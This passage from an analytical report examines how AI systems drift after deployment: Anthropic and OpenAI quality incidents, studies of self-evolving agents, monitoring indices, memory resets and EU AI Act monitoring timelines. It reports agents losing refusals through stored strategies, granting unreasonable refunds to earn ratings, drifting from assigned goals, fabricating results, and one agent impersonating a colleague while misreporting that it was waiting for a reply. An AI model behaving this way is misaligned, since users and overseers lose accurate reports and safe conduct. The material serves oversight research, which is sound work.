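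Privacy rules limited the investigating engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The reports they received seemed to contradict one another because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to that day's change in traffic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems at first looked like normal variation.

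Users noticed the bugs. In *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, Anthropic thanks them for "detailed community reports" that helped it find and isolate the bugs. Anthropic opened that incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing error began. It had caught part of the trouble sooner, since Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions an earlier notice about faults that had affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the repairs two weeks later.

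About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. Two customers could therefore have disagreed about whether Claude had become worse, each correctly describing their own experience. Anthropic did not estimate what the episode cost, though Willison thought it had notably damaged the company's reputation for reliability.

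### What the organisations changed, and whether it worked

The NTSB recommended that navigation systems compare several independent position receivers, and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. The autopilot's maker took steps to stop the use of receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. Two months after the accident, the NTSB had also issued urgent recommendations to warn ship operators and have them check for similar weaknesses, and it later judged the response to all of them acceptable. This is evidence that the industry acted, but not that officers on other ships noticed a drifting position sooner.

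OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These measures address the failures OpenAI had identified, but it published them only days after withdrawing the update, too early for any evidence that they worked.

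Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations, decided to run them continuously on the systems that customers use, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints. These changes soon faced a test, because less than six months after the last repair, users were again complaining about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, is better documented than the 2025 report on why the company's own checks failed. It blames three changes:

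- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

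Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble telling them from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from customers, and an unrelated change to the display hid the memory bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

Anthropic also wrongly called sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reports having 11 such sessions open at once. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

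The 2025 repairs concerned the servers, and Anthropic reports that it could immediately rule the servers out in 2026, although it doesn't explain how. The repeat therefore doesn't mean that those repairs failed at their original purpose. The change in default reasoning was also a different kind of failure, because Anthropic had made it deliberately and told users about it in the product. The company therefore spent most of the 34 days coming to accept that the change was a bad tradeoff, not finding a hidden fault. However, its ability to diagnose a problem from scattered complaints had not improved enough.

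That delay had consequences. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaints nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), and others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

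### Reference points, pace and number of users

| | Royal Majesty | GPT-4o | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Error grew by about half a mile an hour | Abrupt, for everyone within two days | Affected share rose from 0.8% to 16% | Three abrupt changes, for different users |
| Most independent check | Loran-C, which nobody properly compared | Expert testers, whom OpenAI overruled | Users' reports | Users' reports and logs |
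| First to notice | Fishermen | Expert testers, then users | Users | Users |
| Start of the change to repair or accident | 33 hours | About 5 days | 30 days for the routing error | 34, 15 and 4 days |

The ship's officers and OpenAI both had evidence that did not depend on whatever had gone wrong, but gave it less weight than evidence that did. Anthropic's evaluations were independent of its faults, but in 2025 they were not sensitive enough and did not run continuously where the faults were. More checks might not have helped in any of these cases. The ship's crew plotted their position every hour, and plotting it every ten minutes from the same receiver would have given them the same false reassurance.

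The pace of a change also seems to affect how quickly people notice it. The GPT-4o update reached all its users within two days, so people could compare it with the version they remembered from the week before and with what others were posting. The routing error resembled gradual drift, with a small but growing share of requests handled badly, and it lasted six times as long as the GPT-4o problem. Only the ship's error was incremental. Each hour's movement looked like the last, so no officer could have remembered the display looking different.

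These cases can't separate the effect of a change's pace from that of audience size, because the GPT-4o update was abrupt and also reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Claude also had millions of users, and its routing error still lasted a month. How quickly a fault is noticed probably depends on how many people encounter it often enough to be sure of it.

A single user with good records can detect a change without reports from many others. *Mystery solved* (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis in early April 2026 of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 actions by the agent. Because she had kept the files, she could compare Claude's recent work with its earlier work. Few deployers have that much data or the skill to analyse it, but this was system-level monitoring by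 a customer, and it required no access to Anthropic's systems.

### When complaints can reveal drift

Complaints reveal drift sooner when a service has more users. Suppose a service with 100,000 daily users normally receives 100 complaints a day, and a fault affects 1% of users, of whom one in 20 complains. That adds 50 complaints a day. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 10, so the increase would stand out within a day. A service with 1,000 daily users would normally receive one complaint a day, and the same fault would add one every two days. It would take about a month to tell the new rate from the old.

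Real complaints are noisier than this because people repeat what they read online. The complaints may also be wrong. In Furuya and colleagues' experiment, people who watched an unchanged robot reported a change in nearly two thirds of trials. A reader commenting on InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) argues that a drop in quality is obvious to anyone who works with the tool interactively. That may be true of large drops, but the commenter can't know about small drops that nobody noticed, or how often users have complained about a model that was working normally.

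People are also more likely to complain about faults that annoy them. Programmers notice when a coding agent forgets its task, and nurses complained about the sepsis alert because it kept interrupting them. Flattery is less likely to provoke complaints, and the people who tried the new GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. The update might well have stayed in use if it had made the model only slightly more flattering.

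Complaints are less likely to reveal drift in the ranking tool than in any of these systems. The women whose scores fall by six points never see their scores, and a rejection gives them no reason to suspect the tool. The recruiter sees the scores but has no reason to complain, since the tool still supplies plenty of plausible candidates. To detect drift through complaints, the company would at least have to tell applicants that a tool had scored them and give them a way to question the result. Even then, a single company would probably receive too few complaints to reveal a trend. The provider could pool complaints across all its customers, as Anthropic could with reports from users who had never met.

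### The incidents nobody wrote about

These incidents have the same selection bias as the published cases of drift in hospitals, since they became public only because someone noticed. The two companies also chose to explain what happened, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a small increase in flattery in any of them could have gone unnoticed. The times in the table are therefore not typical detection delays. They leave out changes that nobody has found yet, which would make the average longer.

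The same bias affects how successful complaints appear, because a company may publish an explanation crediting users when they are right but has nothing to explain when they are wrong. Engineers therefore cannot tell from published incidents how many waves of complaints had no fault behind them, which they need to know to decide how seriously to take a new wave.

Records made at the time offer a way round this. If the Royal Majesty's cable had slipped back into place on the first night, the ship would probably have reached Boston safely and the NTSB would never have investigated. The printer on the bridge would still have logged hours of impossible courses. Investigators could have searched similar logs from other ships, including ships that had never had an accident, to count how often crews had sailed on without a satellite signal. An AI provider could do something similar by running a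 fixed set of tests on every version it has released, including those that drew no complaints.

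## Experiments on AI agents that change as they work

A provider that tests every version it releases can still miss changes that happen between releases. An AI agent's behaviour can change while its language model stays the same, because the model's response also depends on the text it receives. That text includes the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, entries from its memory and a record of the task so far. If any of these change, the model may treat the same application differently.

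Suppose the ranking tool is such an agent. It might store a note that the recruiter rejected three applicants with career breaks, then mark down the next one. After the recruiter praises a shortlist of people who had just left similar jobs, it might rewrite its instructions to favour recent experience. It might write a small program that reads employment dates but counts parental leave as unemployment, and reuse it on every later application. If the recruiter gives short lists a thumbs-up, it might learn to leave out borderline candidates. It might also misread the job advertisement at the start of a batch of 400 applications and apply the wrong requirement to all of them. That mistake may end with the batch, but the other changes can last for months.

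### Changes that carry over between tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that modify themselves to perform better. One was a coding agent built on Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and stored summaries of strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given the stored strategies, it refused 54.4%, although the model's parameters had not changed. (The paper calls this fall 45%, but it is 45 percentage points.) The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

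Feedback can mislead an agent in a similar way. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and customer ratings in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to agents along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even though this time it harmed the user or the company. No model did this without the histories. The experiment shows that misleading feedback can have this effect, but not how often real feedback is misleading, because the researchers designed the histories.

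One experiment tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was insecure from the start, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Separately, an agent wrote a program to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

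Another agent automatically reorganised the steps it followed when writing code. After 20 rounds, its refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure only produced three answers and combined them into one, so it looked harmless. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but memory still affects newer agents. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in every model tested, biased memories changed the settings agents chose when they used tools. In the ranking tool, such a setting might be the minimum years of experience in a database search. Even a small share of biased memories could produce almost the full effect.

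### Goal drift within a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and emails that encouraged the opposite goal but contained no order to switch.

The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. For example, an agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every model.

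In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. An overseer who checks only an agent's transactions could easily miss a failure to sell, because it leaves no transaction record.

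Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own responses with nonsense, agents often continued the nonsense afterwards. This suggests agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

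The researchers advised against using their test to compare future models, and newer models largely do not drift on it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. But when newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the trading tests.

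Most models recovered better in a second simulation, where they decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. Drift here meant treating people according to medical need, so a drift score measures departure from instructions, not harm.

Asking an agent what its goal is is a weak check for drift. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. But Menon and colleagues found that several newer models identified the right goal and still failed to sell the shares that conflicted with it.

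The most recent results are more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand calls to the model. Between 96% and 100% of their work stayed on the assigned goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but the agent never left the goal. Most of the unplanned work was legitimate, typically because the project had grown after the agent wrote the plan.

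A monitor that compared the agent with its first plan would therefore have raised a false alarm. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is no standard criterion for distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift, and describes this as an open problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to catch as it happens because each action looks plausible, while a check at the end may catch it only after the agent has wasted much work.

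### How early mistakes survive

An agent can also keep its goal but fail because of an early mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. They classified the error that started each failure:

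| Kind of error | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An agent chose wrongly despite having adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted a fact or result it had never observed | 25 |
| Integration | An agent misread or ignored an observation | 10 |
| Coordination | Agents handed over work incorrectly | 8 |
| Interface | A tool or its connection failed | 7 |
| Specification | The original brief was defective | 4 |
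| Environment | An external system caused the error | 1 |

The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, agents kept reusing the resulting false information, and in 36 they departed from an explicit goal, plan or policy. The logs of 68 runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

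The paper uses a simple model to show how much correction matters. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the task. Without correction, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without being ruined. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten do.

The findings on real runs need some caution, partly because a language model, Claude, classified the errors and no human has yet checked a sample. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had earlier marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake they marked. All the runs were failures from collections published in 2025, so they are not evidence of how often agents fail or how the newest models behave.

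Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. In 68% of them, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. Ten steps leave little room for drift within a task. But the agent's memory persists after each intervention, so a person could approve every step of every task while the agent changed from month to month.

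Human review is also a limited remedy for errors within a task. Claude judged from the logs that human review could have addressed 31 of the 95 failures, while a separate model that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed 70. Nobody reran the tasks to test these estimates. Another reason not to rely on human review alone is that programmers missed most silent defects in a coding agent's work.

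### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single number for monitoring groups of agents that work together. The Agent Stability Index (ASI) combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. They fall into four groups of three, and the index uses the average of each group:

ASI = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

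The measures include how consistently the agents answer equivalent questions, which tools they choose, how often they agree with each other, and how often people have to intervene. An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath's figures all come from 847 simulated workflows. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Some passages refer to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, as if Rath had observed real systems, but the methods section describes simulated interactions and artificially generated labels. The results therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift or how well the index would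 detect it.

The formula can also miss a complete change in a single measure. If the settings that an agent uses for its tools change completely and the other 11 measures stay perfect, the index falls only to 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92, which is too small a drop to trigger the alarm. Biased memories caused this kind of change in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. A separate threshold for each measure would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms. The fixed baseline is better suited to slow drift.

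### What leaves a trace

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, ranks the parts of an agent by how easily people can inspect them. Instructions are the easiest, because anyone can compare the text on two dates. People can also read stored memories, but not tell how strongly each one will influence a decision. Changes to a model's parameters are the hardest to interpret and show mainly in behaviour. Extending this ranking to tools and to the record of a task gives the following picture:

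| What changes | What an overseer can compare | What only behaviour reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text on two dates | How much the new wording affects decisions |
| Memory | The entries on two dates | Which entries affect a given decision |
| Tools and procedures | The code and the list of tools | Whether a tool is suitable for a new task |
| The model's parameters | The version, if the provider discloses it | Almost everything about the effect |
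| The record of a long task | The log | Whether the agent is copying its earlier mistakes |

These comparisons are possible only if someone saved the earlier state. Saving it is more urgent when an agent summarises its memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how repeated summarising can move a memory away from the original facts. The ranking tool might first record that the recruiter "slightly prefers" experience in retail, later that the recruiter "prefers" it, and finally that the job "requires" it. Each summary would look like a fair version of the last, so an overseer would need the original note to see the change.

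Reading an agent's memories is not enough to identify which one caused a change in behaviour. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that a suspicious entry may have no effect and that a harmless-looking one may cause the problem. The direct test is to rerun the task with one memory neutralised and see whether the behaviour changes. If an agent consults 20 memories for each of 400 applications a month, testing them all takes 8,000 extra runs. Even then, removing one biased note may change nothing if several others have the same effect.

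### Rerunning fixed test tasks

Reading an agent's files cannot settle how it will behave, so an overseer can also give it the same test tasks on a schedule and compare the results. Shao and colleagues did this with a customer service agent over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, testing it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, the researchers found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Testing on a schedule limited how long the change could go unnoticed and narrowed down which part of the log they needed to read.

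The researchers used the same approach on models that generated their own training tasks, testing the models' safety every ten training steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Repeated tests can therefore find both sudden and slow changes, if they cover the behaviour that changes.

Ten queries are enough to reveal a collapse but not a small problem. If an agent starts to mishandle one query in ten, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of including none of the queries it mishandles. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29 queries.

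Agents built on language models also vary from run to run, so a company may need many test cases to detect a small shift in scores. Suppose the ranking tool's score for the same application varies with a standard deviation of four points. To detect a fall of half a point with the error rates used earlier, the company would have to score the same 790 or so women's applications on two dates. To detect a two-point fall, which the tool in the example reaches after four months, it would need only about 50. Detecting that fall with ordinary applications would require far more, roughly 350, because the company couldn't compare two scores for the same application.

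The test has to use the agent's current memory, instructions and tools. The service agent's underlying model had not changed, so a fresh copy with an empty memory would probably have passed. The agent also must not store the test tasks, or the tests could change it. Fixed tasks can reveal changes in the agent but not changes in the world. If good applications start to look different, the agent will still give the old test applications their old scores.

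### Comparing versions and resetting memory

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends keeping dated copies to spot substantial modifications. These can show what changed and when, but the reorganised coding procedure in Shao and colleagues' study looked harmless on paper, and only testing before and after the change revealed the fall in refusals. None of these experiments covers a provider's update to the underlying model, which a deployer may be unable to inspect at all.

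Restoring an old version can also fail if it restores only part of the agent. Tallam changed an agent's instructions from careful to decisive and let it build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five business tasks. The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the change that remained was

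(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An overseer who compared only the instructions would have found them identical to the originals, even though about two thirds of the change persisted. The test was small and used a single family of models. In a follow-up with two models and ten tasks, answers also remained very different from the originals after the instructions were restored. But the memories in the follow-up were unrelated technical notes, and no test both restored the instructions and cleared the memories, so the extra text alone might explain the difference.

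Clearing the memory and restoring the instructions together should return an agent with a fixed model to its starting behaviour, because the model then receives the same text as at the start. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues' agents without histories made no unsafe choices. A less drastic remedy, telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

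A reset cannot unsend an email, and it does not help if the fault was there from the beginning. Claude judged that restoring the agents' state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failures. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Replacing the model is no substitute for a reset, because several of Menon and colleagues' newer models continued the drift they found in their predecessor's record.

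Regular resets would limit how much drift can build up in memory, but they would also delete anything useful the agent has learned. If the company clears the ranking tool's memory every month, it should save a copy first. Otherwise it will lose the evidence it would need to find out why women's scores had fallen.

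## How long a gradual change could go unnoticed under the Act

A deployer resets or withdraws a tool only once it suspects that something has changed. To work out how long that takes in a simple case, suppose a vocational college uses an AI tool to place each new student in a beginners' or an advanced course, and an exam six months later shows whether the placement was right. Annex III makes such a tool high-risk. The ranking tool is unsuitable for this calculation because most of the applicants it places too low never receive a label.

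The tool places 100 students a month and normally gets 5% of them wrong. It goes on the market in December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin, and starts to drift in January 2028 (month 1). Its error rate rises by five twelfths of a percentage point every month, from 5.4% in month 1 to 10% in month 12, and then stays there.

### The timetable

In month m of the first year, the tool makes m × 5/12 more errors than usual. By the end of that month, the extra errors add up to

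5/12 × m(m + 1)/2

This comes to 32.5 after a year, and every later month adds five. Each month's labels are complete six months after the month ends. The college pools all the labelled placements since the drift began and tests whether the error rate is above 5%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column shows the same test on the combined results of ten colleges where the tool drifts in the same way.

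| End of month | Error rate | Extra errors per college | Months of labels | Chance of an alarm, one college | Chance of an alarm, ten colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.5 | 0 | None | None |
| 6 | 7.5% | 8.8 | 0 | None | None |
| 9 | 8.8% | 18.8 | 3 | 18% | 66% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 22.9 | 4 | 26% | 90% |
| 12 | 10% | 32.5 | 6 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 10% | 47.5 | 9 | 85% | Over 99% |

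A single college first passes the usual 80% mark in month 15 (March 2029), when it has nine months of labels covering 900 placements. A stable tool would get about 45 of these wrong, and the drifting tool gets about 64 wrong. The test raises an alarm at 57. By month 15, the drifting tool has misplaced about 47 more students than a stable tool would have. With immediate labels, the college would have passed the 80% mark in month 9, after about 19 extra errors, so most of the harm happens while it waits for exam results.

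These sums assume that the college knows the normal error rate exactly, knows when the drift began, and doesn't have to allow for repeated testing. Real delays would be longer:

- If the 5% is itself an estimate from 1,200 earlier placements, the college needs 12 months of labels and has them in month 18.
- If it doesn't know when the drift began and includes a stable first year in its totals, it needs 11 months of labels after the drift starts, which takes until month 17.
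- If it tests every month and splits the 5% risk of a false alarm over twelve tests a year, it also has to wait until month 17.

Accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm instead of 5% would save little time. The college would reach the 80% mark in month 13, after 37.5 extra errors.

### Who would have to act, and when

The provider has to write the instructions for use before the drift begins. Their accuracy figure gives the college a baseline, but the European Commission's *Article 13* lists no alarm threshold or sample size and doesn't mention collecting outcomes. One provider might write that the tool is 95% accurate and that staff should use their judgement. Another might tell the college to record every student's exam result, count the errors each month, and report any count of 57 or more in 900 placements.

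Lawyers could disagree about whether the college would have to follow the second set of instructions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the monitoring that Article 26 requires "only passive observation" and argue that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers specify. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, read the article more strictly. They point out that deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use a system as instructed, and think this could include setting up oversight. The stricter reading seems better for a measure as simple as counting errors. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and this wording makes little sense if deployers can ignore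 those measures.

Nobody has any labels from month 1 to month 6, and each placement looks plausible. Teachers may notice within weeks that a student is lost or bored. If the college recorded transfers between courses after three months, and these records were as informative as the exam, the college would reach the 80% mark in month 12 instead of month 15.

From month 7, the college holds both the placements and the exam results, perhaps in different offices. It probably doesn't have to compare them unless the instructions tell it to. Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, but they have no general duty to answer a provider's request for data.

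If the college does compare them, it should find about 39 errors in 600 placements by the end of month 12, rather than the expected 30. A stable tool would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. The college needs only "reason to consider" that the tool may present a risk, not proof, but the risk has to be of the kind defined in Article 79(1). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* shows that this definition comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A college told to expect 5% errors might in good faith consider 6.5% acceptable. It would find 10% harder to defend, but in month 12 it cannot yet see that the rate has reached 10%.

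After an alarm in month 15, the college would almost certainly have to suspend the tool and report it. The authority would then evaluate the tool and, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*, could require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall.

If the errors also amount to a serious incident, for instance because they fall mainly on disabled students and breach equality law, the 15-day reporting period begins. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows the first report to be incomplete and requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. (Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 as the start of this duty too.) The two periods total about three weeks, after 15 months in which no deadline applied.

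Under the first set of instructions, the college might never compare its records. The tool would then have misplaced about 150 extra students after three years. The college would probably have complied with Article 26(5) throughout, and the regulator's strongest case would be against the provider, for failing to collect relevant data.

### What pooling can and cannot do

The provider can combine results from several colleges. If ten colleges each send it their monthly counts of placements and errors, it has 1,000 labelled placements a month and passes the 80% mark with four months of data, which are available in month 10, October 2028. By then the ten colleges have about 229 extra errors in total, or about 23 each, compared with a total of 475 if they had all waited until month 15.

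Each additional college helps less, because the first month's labels still don't arrive until month 7. To reach the 80% mark on those labels alone, the provider would need about 174 colleges. By then, each college would have nearly 12 extra errors, for a total of about 2,000. Pooling data from even more colleges would not shorten the delay further unless labels arrived earlier.

Pooling can also hide drift. Suppose only one of the ten colleges is affected, because it has begun to recruit a different kind of student. Its extra errors are harder to detect among ten times as many placements, so the combined test would not reach the 80% mark until month 28, while a test of the college's own figures would reach it in month 15. A provider should therefore test the colleges separately as well as together. It will then have to manage more false alarms, because ten separate tests at the 5% level have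 a 40% chance of producing at least one when nothing has changed.

The colleges must also count errors in the same way. If one college counts every student who fails the exam and another counts only those who later change course, the difference between their error counts could be larger than the drift.

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information organisations already collect under the Act. This could reveal a fault in a language model that several providers have built into their tools. The provider is better placed to notice a change in the college's tool, because authorities don't routinely receive exam results. The AI Office also has limited staff for all its work, reportedly 125 in late 2025.

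### Logs that expire as the labels arrive

The six-month minimum for keeping logs equals the label delay in this example, so a college that deletes each record after exactly six months has to match it to the exam result on the day the result arrives. The same minimum applies to logs under the provider's control, according to *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

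The problem is worse when the alarm sounds. At the end of month 15, the college has labels for months 1 to 9 and, if it keeps logs only for the minimum period, logs for months 10 to 15, so it doesn't have both for any student.

The college could detect the drift from a running count of errors, but could not explain it. To find out whether the misplaced students had something in common, it would also need the tool's input data on them and the scores it gave. It would have to keep its logs for 15 months, which is the 6-month label delay plus the 9 months of data the test needs. If the provider pooled data from ten colleges, ten months would be enough.

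The Act allows logs to be kept longer, because six months is only a minimum. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* shows that the logs are also meant to help identify risks, and logs deleted before anyone can check the decisions hardly serve that aim. A college could still argue that it had met the minimum, and data protection law discourages it from keeping student records longer than necessary. Replacing names with codes and keeping only the data needed to investigate errors would reduce the conflict.

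### Does the Act look at systems too early?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement". Authorities may receive information that is accurate at the time but does not cover what a system does later. Providers must update their risk assessments and documentation, but can generally do so through periodic reports. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to be able to see continuously how AI agents behave in use.

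However, Article 72 requires providers to collect data throughout a system's lifetime. A provider that knew its labels took six months to arrive, had ten customers and never asked any of them for results would struggle to show that it had collected data "actively and systematically". The European Commission could also ask providers to state their baseline, label delay and alarm threshold in the monitoring plan template it has yet to publish.

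Both sides are partly right about the college. The Act requires the provider to monitor the system after release, but the provider has no general duty to send the results to a regulator. The authority would first hear of the drift when somebody reported a risk or an incident, unless it happened to investigate or received a complaint.

Proportionality is a stronger defence than it might seem, because a college with 100 placements a month cannot learn much from a daily test. A law that demanded one would mainly produce false alarms and paperwork. No monitoring rule could remove the first seven months of delay while the exam remains the only label, but the law can affect whether an alarm comes in month 10, in month 15 or never.

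The critics' case is stronger for agents whose work has no agreed right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating limited housing assistance. No later event shows that a particular allocation was correct, so overseers will never have the labels they need to test an error rate. Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers, who decide which tools and permissions an agent has.

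### Setting the rules beforehand

Baum and colleagues agree that oversight that reacts to an agent's behaviour reaches "structural limits". Checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while checking overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and turns down low-priority requests. Each refusal may look sensible, but a student who keeps asking for supervision can end up without any.

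Their remedy is an agenda that the person in charge writes before the agent starts. It contains rules, values, and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. That person later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The research leader's agenda might forbid the agent from refusing a student's request for supervision without asking first.

Overseers can see in the log the same day whether the agent broke such a rule, whereas they may need months to learn whether a refusal was wise. Baum and colleagues don't describe this advantage in these terms. The rule works only for harms that somebody foresaw, and the placement tool could become less accurate without breaking any rule. The college could still decide beforehand to suspend the tool at 57 errors in 900, so that nobody has to argue about "reason to consider" once the figures come in.

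Baum and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. A documented agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control if nobody reads the results critically. Inspection takes time that an unsupported manager may not have. It is also unclear whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would give the deployer the provider's duties. This uncertainty might discourage deployers from writing one.

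They distinguish being answerable from being at fault. They argue that whoever uses an agent owes an explanation to the people it harms, even after taking every reasonable precaution, and that the provider can owe one too without reducing the user's share. At the college, this would give misplaced students someone to ask for an explanation even if neither organisation had broken the law. The duty is moral and doesn't give the students a legal claim to compensation.

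They conclude that organisations should defer using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and current technology cannot support it. That follows if both conditions hold, but the technology may change quickly, and whether it can support the oversight will differ between an agent that sorts post and one that allocates housing.

### Monitoring every output

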